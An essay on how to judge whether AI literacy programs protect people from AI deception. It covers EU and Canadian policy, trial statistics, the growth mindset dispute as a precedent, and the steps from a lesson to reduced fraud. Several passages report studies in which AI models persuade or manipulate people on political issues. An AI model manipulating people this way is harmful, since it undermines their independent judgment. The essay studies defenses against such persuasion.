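# Judging AI literacy programs as a safety measure: the evidence they should meet

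## What AI literacy programs are and what is claimed for them

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and critically judge AI systems and their output. Schools, employers and governments run programs to teach it. Some researchers and officials also propose it as a safety measure. They argue that people who know how AI works will be harder to fool with deepfakes (images, video or audio made or altered by AI that pass for authentic), harder for a chatbot to persuade, and harder to defraud. Anyone deciding whether to fund a program on those grounds needs evidence that it has these effects, and much of what is called AI literacy has other purposes.

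The programs vary a lot in size. The smallest is a page of tips, such as a bank's short list of warning signs of a scam call, which a customer can read in a minute. A game in which the player sorts real photographs from AI-made ones, or plays a swindler and learns the tricks by using them, might take a quarter of an hour. A library workshop might last an afternoon. Courses run from a few hours to a school term; the one that the Canadian government announced for college and university students in September 2026 lasts three hours. Staff training can take any of these forms. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, mentions options from self-study to advanced training in several stages in *AI literacy*, its guide for organizations. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the systems the organization uses and their risks, and finishing with what each role needs.

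Researchers usually test an intervention, meaning a single lesson, game or message. The public gets a program, which may combine several interventions with a lot of other material. A result for one does not necessarily hold for the other.

### Three aims under one name

One aim is to teach people to use AI well at work. An accountant, for example, learns which tasks a chatbot handles reliably, what to check, and which client data to keep out of it. This kind of program succeeds if people do better work and make fewer mistakes.

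Another aim is to help people understand AI as citizens, so that they can follow an argument about facial recognition in schools, for example, or know that software had a part in refusing a loan. The EU's AI Act includes a similar aim. Its recital on AI literacy, which Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) reproduces, gives "democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy, along with getting the benefits of AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

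Only the remaining aim, protection from deception, is a safety claim. The claim is that people who take the program will believe fewer fakes, lose less money to fraud, or give in to manipulative chatbots less often than they would have without it.

Official definitions tend to combine several aims. The AI Act's definition, quoted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills and knowledge to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" as well as awareness of opportunities, risks and possible harm. A program can satisfy a definition that broad without addressing deception. Because the aims require different skills, success at one is weak evidence of success at another. An accountant who has learned to check a chatbot's arithmetic has had no practice with a phone call in a cloned voice. The aims may even conflict, if a course that makes people more comfortable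 with AI also makes them more likely to believe it. Only measuring deception directly would show whether that happens.

### Who claims protection, and on what evidence

The case for teaching people to resist deception starts from how well AI deceives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, cites a finding that people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. It also cites an experiment with 76,977 participants in which conversations with AI models shifted agreement on policy issues by 12 points on a 100-point scale.

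AI literacy was proposed early as a remedy for manipulation by language models. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024) studied how far people trust these models and whether they notice when a model's statements are manipulative. One experiment looked at the human factors that make a person susceptible. The paper proposed AI literacy to make people more resilient, and "manipulation fuses", tools that monitor a model's replies.

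The idea has since spread to international agendas. In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. One of their goals is better AI literacy, so that the public can avoid manipulation by AI propaganda, scams and fake content. They listed it under societal resilience, which they made a separate heading because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that preventing harm at the source was not enough. Setting this goal is not evidence that any existing program meets it.

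Bengio and colleagues also treat literacy as a resilience measure. They sort such measures by whether they help people resist a shock before it comes, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt afterwards. They place critical media literacy and public education about AI-generated content in the first group, along with rules that require people to disclose synthetic media. But the examples come from precedents that did not involve AI, and they write that there is little concrete evidence that most of these measures work in an AI context. They add that suitable measures may differ from place to place, depending on language, geography and income.

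They are blunter about manipulation. Some researchers have suggested that education or AI literacy could reduce it, they write, but "there is limited evidence for these claims". That could simply mean that few people have looked. But the same passage also reports that labels identifying content as AI-generated have not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are just as likely to be deceived as others.

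Bengio and colleagues cite only one study for the finding about knowledgeable users, and it compares people who already differ in what they know. The finding is evidence against the idea that general familiarity with AI protects people, and therefore against programs that teach how language models work and expect protection to follow. It is weaker evidence against lessons built around deception.

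Seven months after the international report, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested one such lesson, a notice telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them, without describing any particular model's motives. The notice cut the models' political persuasion by about half. It had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI generally, so it does not seem to have worked by making them distrust the technology as a whole.

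This is better evidence than the international report had, and it bears directly on a safety aim. But the result is for a notice rather than a three-hour course, whose effect may need to last for months, since a student who takes one in October may not meet a manipulative chatbot until the spring. The same work describes the result as a proof of concept and leaves for later how the notice affects persuasion that is accurate or socially useful. This matters because a notice that made people distrust everything would also make them harder to persuade.

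### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act makes AI literacy a legal duty, and vendors often cite it when selling programs to buyers in Europe. The duty has applied since February 2, 2025 (Interface, *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, 2026). It covers providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market or into service, and deployers, the organizations that use them.

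Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to bring their staff, and anyone else who operates AI systems for them, up to "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The article gave no test for "sufficient", but the word implied that people should know enough after the training.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, replaced that wording. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, taking into account what those people already know, the setting in which they will use the systems, and the people they will use them on. A new sentence states that the obligation does not require anyone to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

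The legislators explained in a recital that companies and other stakeholders had told them a strict duty to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of organization. They also cited data pointing to an extra compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. The regulation moves some of the work to public bodies. The European Commission and the member states must support organizations' literacy efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Programs could eventually be measured against those objectives.

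For now, compliance largely means making an effort and keeping records. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reads the new text as requiring no specific outcome, and in practice expects organizations to document their training and awareness programs without certifying anyone's competence. A separate article sets more specific training requirements for deployers of high-risk systems, which include certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur also tells organizations that they need no certificate or standard course. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach the duty of care, particularly if harm results, and it recommends that organizations regularly evaluate whether their measures have met their objectives. Such evaluations would produce useful evidence, though mostly about using AI at work.

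Article 4 has little to do with protecting the public from deception, though that doesn't make it a bad rule. It covers employees and contractors who work with AI systems, not the pensioner who answers a scam call or the voter who watches a fake video. A supplier who describes a course as meeting Article 4 is telling the buyer that it helps with a legal duty. The buyer still doesn't know whether anyone who took the course is harder to fool.

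### Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative

Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative addresses the general public. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, launched it on September 9, 2026, in partnership with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. Solomon said the federal investment was $13 million, according to *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative* (2026), a report by the technology news site BetaKit.

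The initiative has separate streams for students, educators and Canadians at large. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) sets out the schedule. From September 21, colleges and universities could join a consortium and offer their students the free three-hour course. Teachers from kindergarten to Grade 12 would get the first chapter of their training, with classroom materials, on the same day and five more chapters over the fall. Community organizations would begin offering the general course later in the year and give feedback before the government opened it directly to everyone.

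All three aims appear in the department's description. The student course is meant to build "workplace readiness skills". The program is also meant to help Canadians in general make informed choices about the place of AI in their lives, and to give people practical knowledge to assess AI-generated information and recognize risks "such as bias, misinformation and privacy loss". The last aim comes closest to a safety claim, and it is one of several items in a three-hour course. At the launch, Solomon, the minister, presented the program as a way to adapt, saying that education "is the best hedge against change".

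Amii's targets are to reach up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 educators. They don't measure how many of those people can afterwards tell a cloned voice from a real one, or hang up on a fraudster. Amii could meet both targets without making anyone harder to deceive, and a course that greatly improved people's resistance to deception could still miss them.

The enrollment counts are still useful for estimating the cost per person. Spread over about 1.05 million people, $13 million comes to roughly $12 each, and less once the general public joins. At that price the program would not need a large effect to be worth having, but enrollment figures cannot show whether it has any effect.

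### How to read a trial

Evidence of an effect comes mostly from trials, which have their own vocabulary. An experiment much like the one with the notice can illustrate nearly all of these terms. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

In a randomized trial, researchers might recruit 2,000 adults and have a computer randomly assign them to two groups of a thousand. One group reads a notice that chatbots may have motives to persuade them. The other, the control group, reads something unrelated of the same length. Everyone then rates their support for a new tax from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot that argues for it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them comes either from the notice or from luck. If people had chosen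 whether to read the notice, the wary ones would probably have read it, and they would have resisted the chatbot anyway.

The control group is needed because scores can change for reasons other than the program. People who take a deepfake quiz twice, for example, may do better the second time from practice alone. An evaluation that only compares students' scores before and after the program will include that improvement in the program's measured effect.

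If the control group moves 10 points toward the chatbot's position and the notice group moves 5, the notice has cut persuasion by 5 points, or by half. The reduction would also be half if the groups had moved 2 points and 1, so results should include the absolute difference alongside the relative one.

Percentages can mislead in the same way. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels on AI-generated videos raised participants' accuracy at identifying them from 10.7% to 21.6%. The gain is 10.9 percentage points, which is the difference between the two percentages. It can also be described as a doubling, which sounds much better, but participants who saw the labels still missed nearly four in five of the AI-generated videos.

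Different trials use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size, written d. This is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation of people's shifts is 20 points, the notice has an effect size of 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. With bell-shaped scores, about 60% of the control group moved more than the average person who read the notice. If the notice had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

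Some of the 5-point improvement might be luck. A confidence interval gives a range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. With a thousand people in each group, the interval here runs from about 3 to 7 points, so the notice very likely works. A trial with fifty people in each group and the same averages would also report a 5-point improvement, but its interval would run from about −3 to 13 points. The notice might then work very well, do nothing, or even make people slightly easier to persuade.

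Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before they see the data, deals with a different source of luck. Without it, a team can measure twenty outcomes, such as support for the tax, trust in the chatbot and willingness to sign a petition, and then write up whichever came out well. Even if the notice had no effect on any of them, on average one of the twenty would have a 95% interval that excluded zero. A graded standard of evidence should therefore rank a preregistered result above one whose outcome the researchers may have picked afterwards.

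Even honest trials can mislead as a group, because positive results are published more often than null ones, a problem called publication bias. Suppose the notice's true effect is only 2 points, and many teams test it with fifty people per group. At that size, a result has to reach about 8 points before its confidence interval excludes zero. If journals accept only the clear positive results, every published trial will show an effect at least four times the true one, and averaging any number of them will not correct the error. Publication bias was one of the issues in the dispute over growth mindset interventions, short school lessons meant to convince students that intellectual ability can develop.

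## The dispute over growth mindset interventions

Growth mindset lessons are a useful precedent for AI literacy programs. They are short, cheap and popular, and schools adopted them before researchers had tested them well. Trials have since covered close to 100,000 students, but researchers still disagree about whether the lessons work. Most of their disagreements would also apply to any other brief lesson for a mass audience.

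### The theory and its early claims

The psychologist Carol Dweck, of Stanford University, developed growth mindset theory over several decades. People with a growth mindset believe that they can develop their intelligence through effort, better strategies and help from others, while people with a fixed mindset believe that it hardly changes. Dweck argues that these beliefs affect how students react to difficulty. A student with a fixed mindset who fails an algebra test may decide that she is bad at math and avoid hard problems from then on. With a growth mindset, she would be more likely to look for another way to study.

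If a growth mindset helps students achieve more, a lesson that teaches it should raise their grades. In *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), who are critics of the lessons, lay out this reasoning in three steps. The lesson gives students more of a growth mindset, the mindset leads them to seek challenges and recover from failure, and those habits raise their achievement. If a later step fails, the lesson can change students' beliefs without raising their grades.

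Proponents originally expected a lot from growth mindset interventions. In *Carol Dweck Revisits the 'Growth Mindset'*, Dweck (2015) told teachers that she and her colleagues had found that changing students' mindsets could boost their achievement. David Yeager, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who later led the best-known trial, wrote with a colleague in 2011 of "large gains in student achievement".

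Much of the enthusiasm for growth mindset interventions rested on a small experiment that Blackwell, Trzesniewski and Dweck published in 2007. They gave growth mindset sessions to 48 seventh-graders and control sessions to 43 others. Grades held steady in the growth mindset group and fell in the control group, and the researchers concluded that the sessions had prevented a decline. But they had assigned whole classes, rather than individual students, to the two groups. Classmates share a teacher and influence one another, so 91 students in intact classes provide less information than 91 students assigned individually. After other researchers had cited the experiment thousands of times, Macnamara and Burgoyne reported in *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature* that the effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the assignment by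 class.

### How the idea spread

Dweck's 2006 book *Mindset* became a best-seller. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, teachers praised effort more and put up motivational posters, and a market for mindset consultants developed. Dweck co-founded a company, Mindset Works, to sell lessons and teacher training, though she told the site she had divested years earlier.

The US Department of Education's research arm awarded Mindset Works $3.5 million to find out whether its main product, Brainology, was effective. Macnamara and Burgoyne point out that the company had by then been selling Brainology to schools for about a decade and telling them that it benefited students.

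Proponents accept part of this criticism. Yeager said in Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching “Growth Mindsets” to Motivate Students* that popular ideas in education spread "way ahead of how ready the science is". Dweck said in the same article that she had once thought growth mindset was a simple concept, but then saw how easily people misunderstood it. An OECD review of the research describes one common mistake, called "false growth mindset", in which teachers take the idea to mean praising effort and neglect to guide students toward strategies that work.

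### What a session contains

Highly trained adults led the early lessons over several classroom sessions. This was too expensive to do everywhere, so researchers wrote shorter versions that students could complete alone online, though they expected smaller effects. The version in the largest American trial has two sessions of about 25 minutes each, roughly 20 days apart.

In the first session, students read that the brain is like a muscle and gets stronger with demanding use, along with some of the neuroscience of learning. Older students and admired adults tell stories on the same theme. In the second session, students apply the idea to their own lives and explain it to an imagined ninth-grader who is struggling at the start of the next school year, because teaching a message is supposed to help them absorb it. The lesson presents effort and changes of strategy as ways to develop ability,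 and never directly orders students to work hard. The control group gets similar-looking material about how the brain works, with nothing on whether intelligence can change.

### The National Study of Learning Mindsets

Most trials recruit schools that volunteer, which may be unusually keen or well run. In *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) wanted a result that would hold for ordinary American public high schools. A research company, ICF, drew a random sample of 139 schools from a list of roughly 12,000, balanced by achievement and by the share of minority students. Sixty-five schools took part and supplied grades, 11 took part but did not supply them, and 63 did not take part. The 65 schools closely resembled the full list on eight official measures of student background and achievement, even though more than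 half of the random sample had been lost. They scored 0.98 on an index where 0.90 is about as good as random sampling.

Software assigned 12,490 ninth-graders, aged 14 or 15, individually to the lesson or the control material during the 2015–2016 school year. Neither teachers nor researchers knew which students had received which. ICF collected the data, and another research organization, MDRC, turned the schools' records into a file of grades without knowing how its decisions would affect the result. Yeager and colleagues then followed an analysis plan they had posted publicly. Their main analysis covered students whose grades were at or below their school's median, because earlier trials had found benefits in that group. They counted every assigned student whose grades they could obtain, including those who had not finished the lesson.

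The lesson reduced lower-achieving students' agreement with fixed-mindset statements by 0.33 standard deviations. It also raised their average grade in core subjects at the end of the year by 0.10 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16), an effect size of 0.11. The share of these students with an average below 2.0, which means mostly D's and F's, fell from 46% to 41%.

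Students who had taken the lesson were also more likely to enroll in advanced mathematics. In the 41 schools with usable records, 36% of these students took algebra II or a higher course in tenth grade, compared with 33% of the control group. This analysis included high achievers, who have little room to improve their grades but can still choose a harder course. The posted plan did not include this analysis, so it is exploratory and carries less weight than the result for grades.

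Yeager and colleagues also tested two moderators, meaning characteristics that predict a larger or smaller effect: the school's achievement level and its peer norms. The effect on grades was smaller in high-achieving schools. To measure peer norms, they let students choose between easy math problems and harder ones that would teach them more, then averaged the number of hard problems chosen by each school's control group. The lesson raised grades more where classmates tended to choose hard problems. In low- and medium-achieving schools in the top quarter for these norms, lower achievers gained 0.18 grade points.

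The lesson changed beliefs by about the same amount in every school, but its effect on grades varied. Yeager and colleagues suggest that students in unsupportive schools may suffer socially for taking on hard work in front of their peers. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign peer norms, so schools where students like hard problems may differ in other ways. The statistical evidence is also weaker here than for the main result, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

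This is an unusually strong trial for a short online lesson, but it was less independent than it first appears. PERTS, the nonprofit that delivered the lesson and ran the random assignment, also offers mindset materials to schools, and the paper has authors affiliated with both PERTS and ICF. Blueprints' *Growth Mindset for 9th Graders*, an entry in a registry of tested programs, notes that the developer carried out the studies.

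Macnamara and Burgoyne also object to the preregistration. They say the team wrote its plan after analyzing part of the data to inform it, which defeats the purpose of preregistering. An early look at the data would make any choice of group or moderator less trustworthy. This would be a bigger problem for peer norms than for the focus on lower achievers, which earlier trials had already suggested. Macnamara and Burgoyne also cite a reanalysis of the same data by Zhu and colleagues, which found a gain of 0.06 grade points among lower achievers, not 0.10.

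### Rival meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by averaging them with more weight on larger studies. Sisk et al. (2018), a team that included Brooke Macnamara, published the first one on growth mindset lessons, *To what extent and under which circumstances are growth mind-sets important*. Across 38 samples with 57,155 students, the average effect on achievement was 0.08. Among the studies that checked whether the lessons had changed students' mindsets, the effect on achievement was significant only where the lessons had failed to change them. If a growth mindset raised grades, the pattern should have been the opposite.

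In the fall of 2022, *Psychological Bulletin* put two larger meta-analyses online within three weeks of each other. Both appeared in print in 2023.

The first, by Jeni Burnette and six colleagues, covered 53 studies and several outcomes, including mental health. The team expected null or even negative results in some groups and asked which groups benefited. They focused on "focal" groups, which each study's own researchers had identified as likely to benefit. Effects varied widely but tended to be more positive in these groups. According to The Hechinger Report, the team concluded that low-achieving and disadvantaged students were the most likely to gain, and that high achievers typically gained nothing.

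Macnamara and Burgoyne were much more critical, concluding that the apparent benefits of growth mindset interventions were probably due to poor design, flawed reporting and bias. Across 63 studies with 97,672 students, they found an average effect of 0.05, which was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias. They also scored each study against ten good practices, such as random assignment of individual students, preregistration and a control group that does a comparable activity. No study followed all ten. The average effect was 0.02 in the six studies that followed at least 60% of them and also showed that the lesson had changed mindsets.

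Macnamara and Burgoyne found that 94% of the interventions had confounds, meaning that the two groups differed in more than the message about intelligence. Often the students who got the mindset lesson also received encouragement to work harder, study tips or help with setting goals, while the comparison group did not. Any of these could raise grades without changing mindset. Macnamara and Burgoyne describe a 2018 experiment by Polley that isolated the mindset message. Both groups received the same advice and encouragement, but only one learned that the brain grows stronger with learning. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure of achievement.

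Proponents reply that practical advice belongs in a good mindset lesson, because a belief does little good unless students know how to act on it. A principal who only wants better grades hardly needs to know which part of the lesson works, but anyone who wants to shorten or adapt it does, so that they don't cut the useful part.

Macnamara and Burgoyne also found that researchers known to profit from growth mindset were two and a half times as likely as others to publish positive results. They counted income from speaking about it, from books that promote it, and from companies that sell it, but not research grants. Dweck told The Hechinger Report that "none of us make money from any product". Macnamara and Burgoyne respond that she still earns speaking fees and royalties. The correlation does not prove bias, since people who have spent years on a lesson may be better at delivering it. Either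 explanation gives a school buying the lesson reason to expect smaller benefits than the developers reported.

### The commentary and the reply

In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) sided with Burnette. They argued that a good meta-analysis studies heterogeneity, the real variation in an effect across people and settings, instead of asking whether an intervention works or not. Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician, illustrated this with a pesticide that helps tomatoes, does nothing for lettuce and kills basil. Averaged over whole gardens it looks useless, but a tomato grower should still buy it. Tipton and colleagues applied Burnette's methods to Macnamara and Burgoyne's data and found a significant benefit for at-risk students.

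Macnamara and Burgoyne dispute that these were the same data. They say the commentators altered information in 22 of the 63 studies beyond what the new method required. For example, five of Yeager's trials involved ninth-graders moving to a new school, which was originally coded as a medium risk of poor grades. The commentators recoded two samples from those trials as low risk. The average effect was −0.02 in those two samples and 0.31 in the samples that stayed at medium risk. Moving weak results out of the at-risk group makes the lesson look more effective for at-risk students, whatever the reason for the change.

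Only three of the 13 studies in the commentators' version of the best-studies analysis were also in the original. The commentators also scored the criterion on financial incentives backwards, so studies gained credit when their authors had an incentive and lost it when they had none.

Macnamara and Burgoyne then reanalyzed their own data with the method the commentators had recommended, which groups related results from the same study, and the estimates hardly changed.

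| Studies included | Average effect, original method (95% interval) | Average effect, recommended method (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Those where the lesson changed mindsets | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) |
| The best available | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | −0.003 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

So the averaging method does not explain the disagreement. These numbers also do not show that the lesson does nothing. The interval for the best studies reaches 0.10, nearly the effect the National Study found among lower achievers. The averages also include high achievers, whom neither side expects to benefit much.

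Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Four of the six commentators, including Tipton and Yeager, had co-written the National Study, and Macnamara and Burgoyne were defending their own paper. On the recoding, though, the reply makes a detailed, study-by-study case. A reanalysis with that many unexplained changes cannot settle whether at-risk students benefit.

### How similar data gave opposite headlines

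Macnamara and Burgoyne started with 63 studies on academic achievement, and Burnette's team started with 32. By Macnamara and Burgoyne's count, Burnette's team left out at least 23 studies that met its own inclusion criteria.

The two teams also treated study quality differently. Macnamara and Burgoyne fixed their criteria in advance and gave most weight to the studies that scored best. Tipton and colleagues thought some of the criteria unreasonable. For example, education researchers often have to assign whole classes or schools to a condition, and preregistration was not yet customary in psychology when some of the older studies were run. Macnamara and Burgoyne answer that 89% of the reports came after preregistration had reached the field. Cutting 63 studies to six also leaves a wide margin of error.

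The choice of student groups probably mattered most. The critics tested 11 characteristics, such as family income and risk of poor grades, one at a time, and none of those important to the theory made a significant difference. Burnette's team used the focal groups the original researchers had named, which might be low achievers in one study and women in another. This follows the original researchers' expectations, if they had them before seeing the results.

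Suppose a lesson has no effect, and a team reports results for four groups of students, each with a standard error of 0.10. By luck alone, the best of the four will show an effect of about 0.10 on average. If the team then says that group was the one it had meant to help, and other teams do the same, a meta-analysis of focal groups will find a benefit of about 0.10 where none exists. This problem doesn't arise when researchers name the group beforehand.

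Finally, the teams asked different questions. Macnamara and Burgoyne asked whether the lessons raise achievement in general, and whether growth mindset is the reason. Burnette's team asked who benefits. "Almost no effect on students" and "better grades for students who struggle" can both describe the National Study. In Macnamara and Burgoyne's data, its effect is −0.01 for higher achievers and 0.08 for lower achievers, or about 0.04 if the two groups count equally. Yeager and colleagues reported 0.11 for lower achievers alone.

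(The 0.08 comes from a draft. Macnamara and Burgoyne preferred it because it covered more participants, while Tipton and colleagues said that the draft's figures were wrong.)

### Trials since the National Study

Further large trials have mostly been disappointing. In *Growth-mindset interventions at Scale*, Ganimian (2020) randomly assigned 202 public secondary schools in the Argentine province of Salta to a treatment or control group. In the treatment schools, ministry staff asked twelfth-graders to read about how intelligence can change, explain the main points in a letter to a classmate and post it in the classroom. Nine in ten treatment schools carried out the lesson as intended, but it had no detectable effect on achievement or on plans for further study. In the journal version, *Growth mindset interventions at scale*, Ganimian rules out even small effects.

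Alam, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2026), in *The (Lack of) Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset Interventions*, report four experiments with nearly 12,000 students at two Canadian universities. Some students took a growth mindset module, and others took one meant to reassure them that worries about fitting in are common and pass with time. Neither module improved grades or kept more students enrolled. The researchers also used machine learning to look for groups that benefited noticeably more than the rest and found none, which weakens the case that a low average hides large gains for some students.

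According to a blog post about the paper, *Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset interventions among college students* (2026), the modules took 30 to 60 minutes and final course grades rose by 0.1 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. Students who had taken the growth mindset module did report stronger growth mindset beliefs in a follow-up survey. Alam and colleagues suggest that fixed beliefs may not have been holding these students back. University students have already succeeded at school, so the result is weak evidence about struggling 14-year-olds.

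The same gap between beliefs and results appeared in England. *Perseverance in the classroom* (Foliano, Hoskins and Rolfe, 2026) found that a program taught by teachers greatly strengthened pupils' growth mindset beliefs but left their national test scores unchanged. The paper also describes a more encouraging French trial (Huillery and colleagues, 2025), in which pupils in disadvantaged middle schools attended three sessions a year for four years, and their test scores and behavior improved. The French trial is weak support for a one-hour lesson, because its program was far longer and also taught pupils that their results depended on their own actions.

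The longer follow-up of the National Study hasn't settled anything yet either. Hecht, Buontempo and colleagues (2024), in *Mindsets, contexts, and college enrollment*, found that students who began ninth grade with more of a growth mindset were more likely to enroll in college four years later. Because this compares students who already held different beliefs, it does not show that the lesson caused anyone to enroll. Yidan Prize's *Measuring the long-term effects of growth mindsets* describes a project Dweck has under way to find out how long the effects of the ninth-grade lesson last.

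Chao, Huang and colleagues (2025) still describe a "vigorous debate" between researchers who doubt that growth mindsets affect skills and education at all and others who think the effects are real but depend on circumstances.

### Where the two sides stand

Proponents can base their case on the National Study, which tested a lesson of under an hour on a sample that resembled the country's public schools. It measured the result in school records and found better grades in a group that earlier trials had suggested would benefit. Even the lower estimate, 0.06 grade points, would be a reasonable gain from such an inexpensive lesson. *What can be learned from growth mindset controversies?* (2020) argues that large studies, including some by third parties, justify confidence in the research. A null result from Canadian undergraduates or Argentine twelfth-graders does not contradict a benefit for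 struggling American ninth-graders.

The critics' best argument is that achievement repeatedly fails to rise when students' mindsets change, although the theory predicts it should. The lessons in Canada and England changed students' beliefs but not their achievement. The average effect is no larger when the analysis includes only studies that changed students' mindsets. Supporters who say the effect depends on context can also explain away any failure afterward, unless they name the favorable contexts before the next trial.

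Both sides accept that the average effect is small, that many trials show no effect, and that the large general gains proponents once promised have not appeared. Dweck agrees that low achievers benefit far more than high achievers, at least in grades, and Macnamara and Burgoyne agree that variation between groups deserves study. The evidence is consistent with a small benefit for lower-achieving students in some American high schools, but it gives little reason to expect one elsewhere without a local trial.

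### What carries over to AI literacy

The dispute leaves four questions to ask about any brief lesson meant for millions of people.

1. Did the outcome change, or only what people believe? Students' answers about intelligence shifted in trials where their grades did not. A course that raises scores on an AI quiz may likewise leave people as easy to defraud as before.
2. How large is the average effect once biased studies are out of the way? The early experiments promised far more than the large trials found, and sellers tend to quote the early experiments.
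3. Who benefits, and did the researchers say so in advance? If a literacy program turns out to help only people over 65, that could be valuable or could be luck. A second trial that names the group beforehand can tell which.
4. Does it still work elsewhere, with other people in charge? The Argentine schools delivered their lesson properly and still saw no benefit, so faithful delivery is not enough.

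The analogy has limits, some of which favor AI literacy programs. A mindset lesson has to change a student's beliefs, then habits, then a year of schoolwork before it affects a grade. A warning about chatbots can work within minutes, as the notice about AI persuasion did. Because it involves fewer steps, its immediate effect could well be larger than any effect in the mindset trials.

The effects of AI literacy programs are harder to measure, however. Schools record a grade for every student, but many fraud victims never report their losses, and most people in a trial will not encounter a serious scam before the trial ends. Literacy lessons can also do harm, since someone who learns to suspect everything may hang up on the bank's real fraud department.

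The biggest difference is that a mindset lesson changes a belief about oneself, which nobody is working to defeat, and the schoolwork does not get harder as students gain confidence. AI literacy programs have to keep up with fraudsters, who change their methods when the old ones stop working, and with AI developers, who keep improving their image and voice generators whether or not anyone is trying to deceive. Advice to count the fingers in a photograph is useful only until the generators draw hands correctly. A literacy program that passed a good trial two years ago may no longer work, even if its teachers deliver it the same way, so its funders would need to keep testing it on new fakes and new scams.

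## The steps between a lesson and a prevented harm

Anyone assessing an AI literacy program should first ask its organizers which harm it prevents. "Deepfakes" is too vague an answer, because a fake video of a politician and a phone call in a cloned voice hurt people in different ways, and a lesson about one may do nothing for the other. The organizers should then be able to list the steps from the lesson to fewer victims. A later step can fail even when people learn what the lesson is meant to teach, as happened in several growth mindset trials.

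### The steps and the evidence for each

Suppose a bank offers its customers a short online lesson to protect them from fraudsters who clone a relative's voice. Eight things have to happen before the lesson reduces fraud.

| Step | In the bank's case | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The customer sees the offer | The share of people at risk who saw it, rather than the number of emails sent |
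| Completion | She finishes the lesson | Completion records, including for the customers most at risk |
| Learning | She can do something she could not do before | A randomized trial with a test straight afterwards |
| Memory | She can still do it when the call comes, months later | A later test of the same people and of the control group |
| Noticing | During the call, it occurs to her that the voice might be fake | A test that people do not know is a test, such as a simulated scam call |
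| Judgment | She decides correctly | Results for both fake and genuine calls, using current voice generators |
| Action | She hangs up and calls her son on his usual number | What people did, rather than what they said they would do |
| Less harm | Fewer customers lose money, and the fraudsters don't just call someone else | Losses among customers who got the offer and similar customers who did not |

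Noticing is the step studies most often skip. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) points out that detection research typically gives people fixed material and explicitly asks them to judge it. Those participants are already suspicious, unlike someone who answers the phone at dinner.

Two experiments in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) show what a warning might change. In the first, which produced the 80% figure for voice clones mentioned earlier, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were AI-generated. They usually answered "same person" when a real person's voice was paired with its clone, but rarely when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so they were not just agreeing with everything.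 In the second, 300 people knew that some clips were AI-generated, and they identified 60.8% of the clones. The tasks are too different for the gap between these results to measure the effect of a warning, but a scam call is more like the first task.

### A worked calculation

Each step loses some people or some of the effect, and these losses compound. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) provides figures for two of the steps. It tested five short lessons with American adults, and the most effective was a set of tips about common errors in AI images, each with an example. Immediately afterwards, people who had seen these tips identified 74.3% of fake images, compared with 61.3% in the control group, a gain of 13 points. Two weeks later the figures were 68.4% and 63.5%, so about 38% of the gain remained, and the difference was no longer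 statistically significant.

Now suppose a government offers the same tips to everyone. It reaches 40% of the population, and half of those people finish. Both figures are illustrative assumptions.

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.38 × 13 points ≈ 1 point

Averaged over the whole population, people would catch roughly one more fake in every hundred. Better delivery would increase that gain, but even if everyone took and finished the lesson, it would be only about 5 percentage points after two weeks.

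The 1-point estimate is also high, because the participants knew they were supposed to look for fakes. If we also assume that people outside the experiment question only a quarter of the fakes they see, the gain falls to a quarter of a point. Recognizing a fake is different from deciding not to share it, so the same experiment asked people separately whether they would share each image.

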